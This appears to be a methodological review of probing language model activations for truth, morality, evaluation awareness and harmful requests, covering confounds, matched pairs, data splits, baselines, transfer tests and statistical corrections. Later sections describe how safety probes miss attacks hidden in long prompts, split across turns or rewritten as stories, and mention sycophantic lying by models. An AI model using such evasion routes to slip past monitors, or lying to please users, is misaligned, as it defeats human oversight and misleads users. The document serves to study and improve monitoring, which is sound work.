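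Roger also computed the difference between the average activations of true texts and false texts, and removed this one direction from all activations. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels then fell to about 50%.

Twenty orthogonal directions can each predict truth even though removing a single direction destroys the signal. Suppose that every true text has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1, …, −1). Each unit then separates the two groups perfectly, and the units are orthogonal to one another. The difference between the averages points along (1, 1, …, 1), and removing that direction gives every text the same activation.

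Burns argued that the 20 directions might therefore be equivalent for practical purposes. Many different boundaries between two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space can sort the texts in the same way. Burns took the removal result as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature.

The removal result is weak evidence for this. A commenter simulated data with two separate informative dimensions, and after the difference between the averages was removed, no linear classifier had decent accuracy there either. This happens because once the two groups have the same average, no unit correlates with the label, so a least-squares probe gives every unit a weight of zero. Accuracy can stay above 50% in unusual cases, such as when a few extreme texts distort the average, but a large drop is normal however many properties the activations encode.

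Two probes can be equally accurate and track different properties. If each is 91% accurate, they must agree on at least 82% of the test questions, but they could still disagree about questions that nobody can check. To find out whether they track the same property, researchers would have to compare them on texts that have one of the possible properties but not the others.

### Why a constant guess gives a loss of 0.2

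Roger also measured the probes' CCS loss on new questions and compared it with the loss of a probe that gives every text the same probability p. The constant probe's loss is p² + (2p − 1)². The slope of this loss is 10p − 4, so the minimum is at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. A guess of 0.4 beats 0.5 because the confidence term, p², is smaller at lower probabilities, while the consistency term, (2p − 1)², barely changes near 0.5.

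On the test questions, the trained probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2, and they often confidently rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. A CCS probe can be accurate even without the consistency that was supposed to identify truth. For example, if it gives a correct "Yes" 0.95 and an incorrect "No" 0.90, the loss is about 1.5, but the answer depends on the average of 0.95 and 1 − 0.90, which is 0.525 and still counts as "Yes". Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that CCS needs no labels, so researchers can include the questions they care about in the training data.

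### Any property can satisfy the consistency condition

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss does not favour truth over any other way of dividing questions into two groups. Let h(q) be any function that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) has zero loss, because the two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero. This probe answers "Yes" exactly when h(q) = 1.

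A second theorem starts from any probe. Wherever its answer differs from the one we want, we replace each of its two probabilities, p, with 1 − p. This reverses the answer without changing the consistency loss. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats high and low probabilities alike, so the researchers used a symmetric version.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Linearity hardly restricts a probe on a small training set. Burns and colleagues trained on 1,200 texts from most datasets, fewer than the 4,096 units in a layer of GPT-J, so a linear probe could usually fit almost any division of the questions. Most of these divisions would fail on new questions. Those that generalize are the ones the activations encode in a regular way, and truth need not be the most prominent of these.

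Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each review appeared in two texts, one that ended by calling it positive and one that ended by calling it negative. The researchers then added "Banana" to both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both texts for the rest. CCS identified the sentiment of the reviews well without these words, but its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when they were added. Many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, also mostly separated the texts by the added word.

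PCA finds the direction in which the pairs differ most and doesn't use consistency, but its answers matched those of CCS more often than their accuracies alone would predict. This suggests that CCS's results come mainly from the paired texts and whatever property is most prominent in them. Similarly, when the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review.

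Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that models have only a few truth-like features. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs may be consistent. They have less evidence for this. In a companion post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues report that they built a dataset to show CCS finding the mistaken beliefs of people with a particular political stance, but got only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. The Alice result also has a simpler explanation, since the probe may have detected only whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

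### Models encode combinations of unrelated features

In the banana experiment, both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give both the same probability and have a high loss. To pass, the probe has to give a high score to "positive … Banana" and "negative … Shed", and a low score to the other two combinations. This is an exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

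Even if linear probes can read two features, A and B, a linear probe cannot normally read their XOR. If the four combinations of A and B lie at the corners of a square, no straight line can separate the two corners where exactly one feature is present from the two where both or neither are. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four corners right, or 75%. It can do better only if the activations contain another direction for the XOR.

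Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, suggested that the model did have such a direction. Subtracting the averages removes the direction for "positive" and "negative" but not the XOR. Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, found Shah's suggestion so implausible that he set out to disprove it.

Marks used about 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated. He put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the others, ran them through Llama-2-13B and recorded the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. On held-out statements, a linear probe predicted almost perfectly whether a statement either started with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both, even though there is no obvious reason for a model to compute this. Marks got similar results for every pair of features he tried.

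Layers with random weights might produce such directions by accident. To check this, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the distribution of its weights. Probes could still detect whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but they no longer exceeded 75% accuracy on the XOR, so the XOR direction depended on training.

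It is less clear how general the effect is. One researcher at first got no more than 75% accuracy in a similar test on product reviews with another model. Another passed artificial data through small random networks and found that XORs became readable if the input contained many copies of each feature, so training is probably not the only way to produce readable XORs.

If models encoded the XOR of every set of features, N features would give 2ᴺ − N − 1 new combinations, one for each subset of two or more. Ten features would give 1,013 combinations, and twenty would give more than a million. If the features vary independently and are each true half the time, their XORs are all uncorrelated with one another, and linear probes on d units can produce at most d uncorrelated patterns. Llama-2-13B has 5,120 units per layer, and 13 features already have 8,191 non-empty subsets, so a layer could not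 linearly encode all their XORs exactly. Shah expected combinations of three or more features to be much rarer, which would leave something closer to N² candidates than 2ᴺ.

### Does low salience make the combinations harmless?

Marks identified a new way for probes to fail. Suppose we train a probe for truth (A) only on statements about geography, so that B, "is about another subject", is always false. A and "A XOR B" then have the same value in every training example. If both directions are equally salient, meaning that the activations vary equally along them, the probe will rely on both equally. In statements about other subjects, B is true, so "A XOR B" is the opposite of A. The two contributions cancel, and accuracy falls to 50%.

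In practice, truth probes often carry over to new kinds of text, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found for probes with limited supervision. Marks's probe worked well on "Bob" statements after training only on "Alice" ones. This is probably because basic features are more salient than their XORs. When Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared in the first and "Alice" in the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

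A probe for A generalizes better when the XOR is less salient. Suppose the activation moves by 1 along the direction for A and by s along the direction for the XOR. A probe trained on texts where the two coincide separates the classes by a margin proportional to 1 + s². On texts where the XOR is reversed relative to A, the margin shrinks to 1 − s² on the same scale. With s = 1 the margin is zero, but with s = 0.5 it only falls from 1.25 to 0.75, and the probe would still classify every text correctly unless the activations were noisy.

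Shah thought we should expect such a difference in salience. Some XORs may be by-products of other computations, and these should be weaker when they combine more features. Others may be useful, because a model that has directions for A, B and their XOR can read off any logical function of A and B linearly. But basic features are usually more useful for predicting text, so training should make the model represent them more strongly. On this view, a probe that picks up an XOR has learned an ordinary spurious correlation in the training data.

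Marks accepted that the XORs might not matter much, but he was not satisfied by the explanations for their low salience. He was more worried about what would follow if they did matter. Researchers can vary a dataset to separate truth from a few plausible rivals, such as "true according to Alice", but not from every logical combination of the model's features.

The banana experiment suggests that low salience is not a reliable safeguard. The probe relied on an XOR that was more prominent than the truth of the statement. The truth of these texts is itself the same kind of combination, since it depends on whether the sentiment of the review matches the last word. Salience therefore depends on the data as well as on how basic a feature is, and a combination that has low salience in one dataset may dominate another.

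Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with less artificial distractions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and altered one of the two at random, for example by adding extra punctuation or a character who agreed with it. More salient alterations reduced accuracy more. On political statements, most methods found political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. The methods tested included CCS, PCA, prompting methods and a probe trained on easy labelled examples, and none did reliably well. Combining several unsupervised predictors, in the hope that one of them tracks truth, helped only partly.

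### How training could produce a truth direction

Many directions can pass a consistency test even if training favoured none of them. There would be more reason to think a direction represents truth if it helped the model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a truth direction does help, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects a false statement can then assign a higher probability to further false ones.

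They found some support for this in a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event really happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were of events that certainly did not happen. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.090%.

The researchers then trained small networks on artificial sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes were correct in a fraction ρ of the sequences and random in the rest. With many possible attributes, a network that identifies the sequence's type can reduce its loss on the second attribute by up to H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits. This is one bit if half the sequences are true, and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

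That small gain was enough for a one-layer network to develop a truth direction when 99% of its training sequences were true. The network memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the memorised answer after a false statement. When every training sequence was true, no truth direction appeared in these networks.

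A simplified version of the network shows how this can work. For each subject, the network adds the attribute it has memorised and subtracts the subject itself. For each attribute, it adds the matching subject and subtracts the attribute. These contributions largely cancel after "France, Paris" but not after "France, Rome", so the activation vector is longer after the false statement. Layer normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length, so whatever else the vector contains ends up larger when the statement is true. This makes the next prediction more confident and allows a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the normalisation, no linear probe could separate the two in this network.

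A direction that arises in this way is readable, but the network has also learned it and has a use for it. The evidence from a full-sized model is less direct. In Llama-3-8B, the correct ending of a factual statement was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but it does not show that Llama uses the same mechanism, and the researchers think it probably doesn't.

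The theory also does not separate truth from agreement with the most common claims in the training text. In the artificial data, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often, so the direction tracks that agreement. If a misconception were more common in the training text than the correct answer, the same process would put the misconception on the "true" side.

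## Choosing data so that the property is not mixed with format, wording or source

To find out whether a direction tracks truth or something that usually accompanies it, researchers need data in which the two come apart. If they never do, no later analysis of the activations can separate them. The procedure has five steps:

| Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| List the other properties that could vary with the label | One of them occurs with only one label |
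| Build matched pairs that differ in little except the label | The halves of the pairs differ consistently in length or in a recurring word |
| Keep related items on one side of the train and test split | Accuracy changes sharply, up or down, when whole groups move together |
| Train a baseline on surface features alone | The baseline scores about as high as the probe |
| Test on data of a different kind | Accuracy falls to chance or below it |

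### Listing what else differs between the classes

Before running the model, the researcher lists other properties that might differ between the classes, such as length, punctuation, topic or source dataset, and counts how often each occurs with each label. Adding or dropping texts can correct a mild imbalance. The problem is more serious when a property occurs in every text with one label and in none with the other, because no example in the data can then show whether a probe detects that property or the intended one.

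Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, describes a case from research on evaluation awareness, which asks whether a model represents the fact that someone is testing it. Several studies had scored their directions on the same 400 texts, each labeled "testing" or "deployment". The testing texts were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment texts were real requests from users. A direction that responds only to the multiple-choice format could therefore score very well.

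### When source and label coincide

Sahoo and colleagues had an extreme form of the same problem because their deductive, inductive and abductive tasks each came from a separate benchmark. They tried to solve it statistically. A probe for the benchmark's name and one for the type of reasoning both scored perfectly. Their scores had to match because the two labels divide the 750 tasks in exactly the same way.

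Sahoo and colleagues then looked at individual clues, including the number of answer options, which was two for the abductive tasks and four for the others. They report that a classifier given only this number got 33.3% of the tasks right, but that understates how much the number reveals. Answering "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four would be right on 500 of the 750 tasks, or 66.7%. When they kept only the four-option tasks, a probe still separated deductive from inductive ones almost perfectly, so the benchmarks differed in more than the number of options.

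The main test was to fit a formula for each unit that predicts its activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and then subtract the prediction from the activation. Regressing out format in this way brought accuracy down to chance.

Accuracy had to fall because the formula includes the benchmark, so its best prediction is roughly the average activation for that benchmark. Subtracting that prediction leaves every benchmark, and so every reasoning type, with an average activation of about zero. A linear probe normally fails when the class averages are equal.

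Suppose one unit responds only to the type of reasoning, with a value of 5 for deductive tasks, 0 for inductive and −5 for abductive ones, plus some noise. The subtraction leaves only the noise. It would do the same to a unit that responds only to the layout of each benchmark, so the test cannot show which of the two a unit responds to.

The design therefore shows only that format could explain the perfect score, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that format explains everything. That possibility is still a good reason not to treat the score as evidence that the model represents types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length. This would leave each benchmark's vocabulary in place, so a high score could still reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning.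 They also propose building new benchmarks in which all three types of reasoning share the same format and vocabulary, which would address the cause of the problem.

Their other evidence does not resolve this. They compared the model's written solutions with descriptions of the three types of reasoning and assigned each solution to the most similar description. The assigned type matched the intended one 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They took this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all the tasks. With 750 solutions, though, the difference is about five standard deviations, so the solutions probably do differ somewhat between types. Those differences might come from vocabulary.

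They also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model works. The direction was the difference between the average activations for two reasoning types, and they added it while the model retried at most 15 tasks it had got wrong. With this direction, the model solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The improvement over random directions was not statistically significant by the usual standard, but it amounts to about one task in 15, and an experiment this small could easily miss a real effect.

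### Building matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two texts that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. The pairs also need to balance each other, because a word that appears mostly on one side becomes a clue. For example:

- "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Italy" (false)
- "Rome is in Italy" (true) and "Rome is in France" (false)

In a set of four statements that pair two cities with two countries, each city and each country appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word gives the two true statements the same total score as the two false ones, since both pairs contain the same words. It therefore cannot score both true statements above both false ones.

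These four statements still confound truth with whether the city and country belong together. Adding "Paris is not in Italy" and other negations separates these two properties. Each additional two-valued property doubles the number of combinations to cover, so balancing ten properties takes 1,024 kinds of text. Researchers can balance only the properties they have thought of, and a model may also encode combinations of features, such as their XOR, that nobody has listed.

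Some properties are hard to isolate even in closely matched pairs of sentences. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied how language models come to represent whether an action is moral. In one set of 240 pairs, the sentences differed by a single word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A classifier based only on word counts reached 86% accuracy on this kind of pair, so a probe could succeed by recognising loaded words.

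Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote another 200 pairs in which the action stays the same and milder words change its moral status. In one pair, someone lies to her parents either to "protect" or to "humiliate" her younger brother. A program checked that the two halves of each pair differed by at most two words in length and shared at least 60% of their content words. It also rejected any sentence with a word from a list of 47 strong terms, such as "murder". The word-count classifier's accuracy fell to 63%. It stayed above 50% because the words that change are still clues. The dataset took about five rounds of rewriting because the requirements on overlap and meaning were hard to meet together.

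### Keeping related items on one side of the split

Matched pairs create a new problem if the researcher splits the statements at random. A probe may train on "Paris is in France" and then be tested on "Paris is in Italy", which it will get wrong if it has learned that statements about Paris are true. On a random 80/20 split, a probe that learns only which label goes with each city would score about 10%. About four-fifths of the test statements have their partner in the training set, and the probe gets all of these wrong. It guesses on the rest and gets about half of them right.

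The same thing can happen when the activations separate true from false perfectly. Suppose each activation is the sum of a direction for its city, with strength 1, and a truth direction, with strength +0.05 for true statements and −0.05 for false ones. All the directions are perpendicular. The training set has one statement about each of n cities, half of them true, and the test set has the opposite statement about each city.

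Many sets of weights fit the training data. The smallest one gives a city the weight +a if its training statement was true and −a if it was false, and gives the truth direction the weight 0.05na. Now take a city whose training statement was true. Its test statement is false and should score below zero, but the score is:

a − 0.05 × 0.05na = a(1 − 0.0025n)

With 200 cities the score is +0.5a, so the probe classifies the false statement as true. It makes the opposite mistake for the other cities, so its accuracy is 0%. With 1,000 cities the score would be −1.5a, and the probe would classify every statement correctly.

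A grouped split fixes this by putting both statements about a city in the training set or both in the test set. In this example, the two training statements about each city then have opposite labels, so the city weights drop to zero. The probe has to use the truth direction and classifies every statement about a new city correctly, even with only 200 cities.

Related items with the *same* label have the opposite effect. If a true statement is in the training set and a paraphrase of it is in the test set, a classifier can get the paraphrase right just by recognising the topic, which makes accuracy too high. Comparing a random split with a grouped one reveals both problems. Only five of Noël's 400 texts repeated an earlier one, so grouping barely lowered the AUROC of a word-based classifier, from 0.994 to 0.993.

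Some studies report the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is larger, because a direction can point either way. Reblitz-Richardson scores the word-count baseline this way, but with a grouped split. With a random split of matched pairs, this practice would make a probe that had only memorised cities look excellent, because its 10% accuracy would be reported as 90%.

### Comparing the probe with a surface baseline

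A surface baseline is a classifier that uses only simple properties of the text, such as its length, words or source. It should use the same data split as the probe. On the evaluation-awareness texts, Noël found that a classifier using the counts of 725 different words reached an AUROC of 0.993, while one using only length reached 0.595. Words such as "choice" predicted testing, while words such as "write" and "message" predicted deployment.

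When a baseline matches the probe, the test could not have distinguished a probe that reads the intended property from one that reads the wording. The match doesn't prove that the probe uses the same clues as the baseline. In Noël's case the comparison is also uneven, because the baseline was trained on labels from this dataset while the published directions came from other prompts.

A probe that beats the baseline must be using information that the baseline lacks, but that information may still be simple. Reblitz-Richardson divided the 200 mild pairs into four types, trained on three and tested on the fourth, which shared almost no contrasting words with the others. Probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, were right 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a word-count classifier. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral value from context.

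That conclusion may be too strong. In a word-count classifier, "safe" and "protect" are unrelated features, whereas a language model's embeddings usually place words with similar meanings near each other. In published examples from three of the four types, the moral half has the more positive word: "protect" against "humiliate", "safe" against "hurt", "innocent" against "guilty". A probe that detects only how positive individual words are could do well on these examples. A probe on the embeddings alone would therefore be a stronger baseline than word counts. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, which is some evidence that the model adds information beyond the individual words.

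### What probes for harmful prompts pick up

Surface baselines matter in practice because developers want to use probes to detect dangerous requests. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. As in earlier work, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. The probes classified more than 98% of held-out prompts from the same datasets correctly. A simple classifier that counted single words or short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

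To find out what the probes relied on, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in the harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless, depending on the model and dataset.

GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts from two of the datasets, keeping their harmless meaning. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of the rephrased prompts as harmless. Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

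These experiments are better evidence than the word-sequence baseline because they change content and phrasing separately, but the separation is imperfect. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original terms, which can produce odd sentences, and rephrasing may have removed that oddness along with the original phrasing.

The probes also failed on other datasets. They correctly classified between 79% and 95% of a new set of harmless prompts, but at most 43% of the prompts in either of two new harmful sets, and in some cases almost none. A probe that labels every prompt harmless would score zero on a set of only harmful prompts, so a score near zero there does not show that the probe has the classes reversed. For one of the harmful sets, the average of a probe's accuracy on harmless and harmful prompts was between 45% and 58%, which is close to guessing.

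When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models could therefore make the distinction, but the probes did not detect it. Wang and colleagues see this as a weakness of probing itself, since different kinds of classifier failed in similar ways. The training data may be a better explanation. None of the probes had cleaned prompts among their harmless training examples, so they could fit the data using phrasing alone. The experiments do not show what probes would learn from matched pairs.

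### Testing on data of a different kind

Testing a probe on a different kind of data is a stronger test than a held-out score, because a confound is less likely to have the same relation to the label in both datasets. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on LLaMA-13B with statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. The probes were at least 92% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. The two kinds of statement have little in common, so wording is unlikely to explain this accuracy. Probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text did poorly where likelier statements were not more often true, which is evidence against the explanation that the number-trained probes only detect likely text.

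Truth directions did not always transfer as well between datasets. For each dataset, Marks and Tegmark computed the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average activation for true ones. The directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities were almost perpendicular, and those for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were almost opposite.

They proposed that the direction measured in each dataset mixes truth with a confound whose relation to truth changes between datasets. Suppose truth is the direction (1, 1), and the association between a city and its country is (−1, 1). In affirmative statements the two are positively correlated, so the measured direction is (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2). In negated statements they are negatively correlated, so it is (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0). These two directions are perpendicular, even though the model represents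 truth the same way in both datasets. Their average is (1, 1), because the confound cancels. As this explanation predicts, training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer.

Poulis and colleagues compared two directions related to truth across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one that reverses under negation and one that does not. At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the other for about 9%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the direction that does not reverse dominated. An earlier study had concluded from layer 12 alone that models represent truth in two dimensions. Poulis and colleagues argue that layer 12 is only an intermediate stage of the model's computation.

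They also made the statements harder without changing the subject. Probes for simple city statements worked on statements that joined two facts with "and", but failed when the model had to count cities in a list of three or more, as in a claim that exactly two cities on a list of five are in Germany. Training on harder statements did not fix this. Probes trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on lists of five, and even those trained on lists of five reached only about 0.75 on new lists of the same length.

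This could be because the model represents truth differently when it has to count, or because it has not worked out whether the statement is true. To tell which, we would need to check whether the model can judge the statements correctly, but Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with model performance to future work. A transfer test is therefore most informative on questions that the model can answer.

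A failure to transfer also doesn't show that no general direction exists. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes for any one kind worked well on the others. However, they did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying:

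- *Sycophantic lying*, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
- *Expectation-inverted lying*, in which the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

Probes trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A result below 0.5 makes sense, because the true statements in the probes' training data had the label "lie".

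Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on each. They conclude that general truth directions exist alongside domain-specific ones, and that training on a single domain often fails to find the general ones. To support this, they removed the directions that worked across domains and searched again within each domain. The new directions were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

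The joint probe is weaker evidence that the model has a single general notion of truth. The model might instead have separate, perpendicular truth directions for geography and fiction, with statements of each kind scoring zero on the other kind's direction. A probe that adds the two scores would then classify both kinds correctly, although the model has no truth feature that covers both. Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility. Researchers could test it by leaving one domain out of the training data and checking whether the joint probe still works on that domain.

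How well a probe transfers can also depend on the model's training. Probes for four of the kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which had only learned to predict text, and 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that passes a transfer test on one version of a model may therefore need retesting after further training.

### Changing only the prompt

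The prompt around a statement can affect the truth direction as much as the statement's topic does. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". The truth directions for the two versions had little in common. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts about cities with the question, but not without it. Neither version helped with the statements that required counting. A study that uses only one prompt could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how general a truth direction is.

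Noël measured this effect for evaluation awareness. The usual method takes the average activation on prompts that announce a test, subtracts the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use, and scores each model by how well the resulting direction separates other texts. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six of suggesting ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs of prompts around identical tasks, which gave 36 directions for each model.

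For four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair of prompts used. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had reported opposite results on whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size, and both results lie within this range.

Noël calculated the trends separately on two halves of the test texts, and they largely agreed, which is evidence against noise even though each correlation covers only four models. The trend therefore depends on the prompts, and it also took both signs in two other model families. Directions from the same pair of prompts but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of prompts had an average similarity of 0.37, which is still far higher than for random directions,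 so the prompts do have something in common.

Adding more test texts would not make the comparison between models reliable, because most of the variation comes from how each model responds to each prompt. This variation was 13 times as large as the variation from how each model responds to different texts. Noël estimates that ranking the models reliably would take about nine pairs of prompts, even if the models really differ as much as published scores suggest.

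### Training on more varied data

When a probe does poorly on a new kind of data in a transfer test, researchers can add that kind of data to the training set. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless training data included "hard negatives", such as questions about past security breaches or requests to check code for vulnerabilities. These serve much the same purpose as matched pairs, since they stop a probe from succeeding merely by detecting that a prompt is about security.

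The test data also differed from the training data by design. For example, the harmless prompts used to choose the probe's threshold were unrelated to coding, while those in the final test were all about coding. Prompt length caused the largest problem. A linear probe that averaged its score over all the tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a few harmful sentences have almost no effect on the average.

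An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did little better when trained only on short prompts, missing 87.9% of the attacks in long prompts. Training it on long prompts as well reduced this to 1.3%, but raised the false alarm rate on harmless long prompts from 0% to 1.2% and cost 22 times as much.

Changing how the probe calculated its score also helped. Another probe scored windows of ten tokens and used the highest score, so that harmless text elsewhere could not dilute the signal. It was trained only on short prompts but missed just 3.0% of attacks in long ones. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable probe and varied training data.

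The gains on other kinds of attack were uneven. The attention probe trained on data that included long prompts still missed 29% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 36% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to avoid detection.

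## Correcting for the search over layers, units and directions

Even with well-balanced data, researchers rarely know in advance which layer, unit or direction to test. They usually try them all and report the best, which exaggerates the result even on held-out data.

Suppose probes at 40 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.60, and the small test set adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 40 will score about 0.71 on average. This score overestimates the chosen layer's true AUROC because the researcher used the test statements to choose the layer, even though the probes never trained on them.

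### Selecting and scoring on the same data

Many brain imaging studies had this problem. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, asked why so many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. Both measurements are noisy, which limits how strongly they can correlate. If repeated personality tests correlate at 0.8 and repeated scans at 0.7, even a perfect underlying relationship should give a correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.7), or 0.75.

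Researchers explained the methods they used in 53 articles. For 28 of the articles, they had computed a correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation for those voxels in the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. At a threshold of p < 0.01, about 100 voxels pass by chance. With 10 subjects, a voxel needs a correlation above about 0.72 to pass, so the procedure can only produce high correlations.

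A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse, because at p < 0.001 a voxel needs a correlation above about 0.85 to pass. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, argued that the correlations were inflated mainly because studies used small samples with strict thresholds. Another reply, *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), defended searching the whole brain as a valid way to find regions where a correlation exists. These positions are partly compatible, since a properly corrected search can show that a correlation exists even though the strongest correlation it finds will still be too high.

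*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, gives an example closer to probing. The researchers used all their data to select voxels that responded differently to different conditions. They then split the data, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the type of object a person was viewing and the task they were doing with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random noise. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on noise fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object. A researcher who selects units for a probe should therefore set the test data aside first.

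### Adjusting the significance threshold

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. If a researcher tests m candidates and wants the probability of any false positive to be at most α, a candidate counts as a match only if its p-value is at most α/m. The total risk is then at most m × α/m = α, even if the candidates are correlated. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.00125 for 40 layers and about 0.00000024 for the 204,800 units of Qwen3-14B. The stricter threshold makes the test miss more real matches. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

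The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the average share of false positives among the accepted candidates. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and accepts the first k candidates. Suppose the four smallest p-values from 40 layers are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005, so the method accepts all four layers, while Bonferroni accepts only one. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a researcher who wants a list of units for further study and can tolerate a few mistakes. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent.

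None of these methods corrects the reported strength of a match.

### Choosing the layer on separate data

A researcher can get a fair estimate of a correlation's strength by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another. Robbani (2026) did this in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, a study of how Mistral-7B represents demographic groups. Robbani measured the distances between different groups' activations, then correlated these distances with differences between the groups' answers in real opinion surveys. The search covered 1,089 locations in the model, including 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens.

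For groups defined by age and political party, the best head had a correlation of 0.74. Robbani then chose heads using three prompt wordings and scored them on a fourth, or chose them on half the groups and scored them on the other half. The correlation fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. For groups defined by race and religion, where the signal was weaker, the same methods lowered it from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

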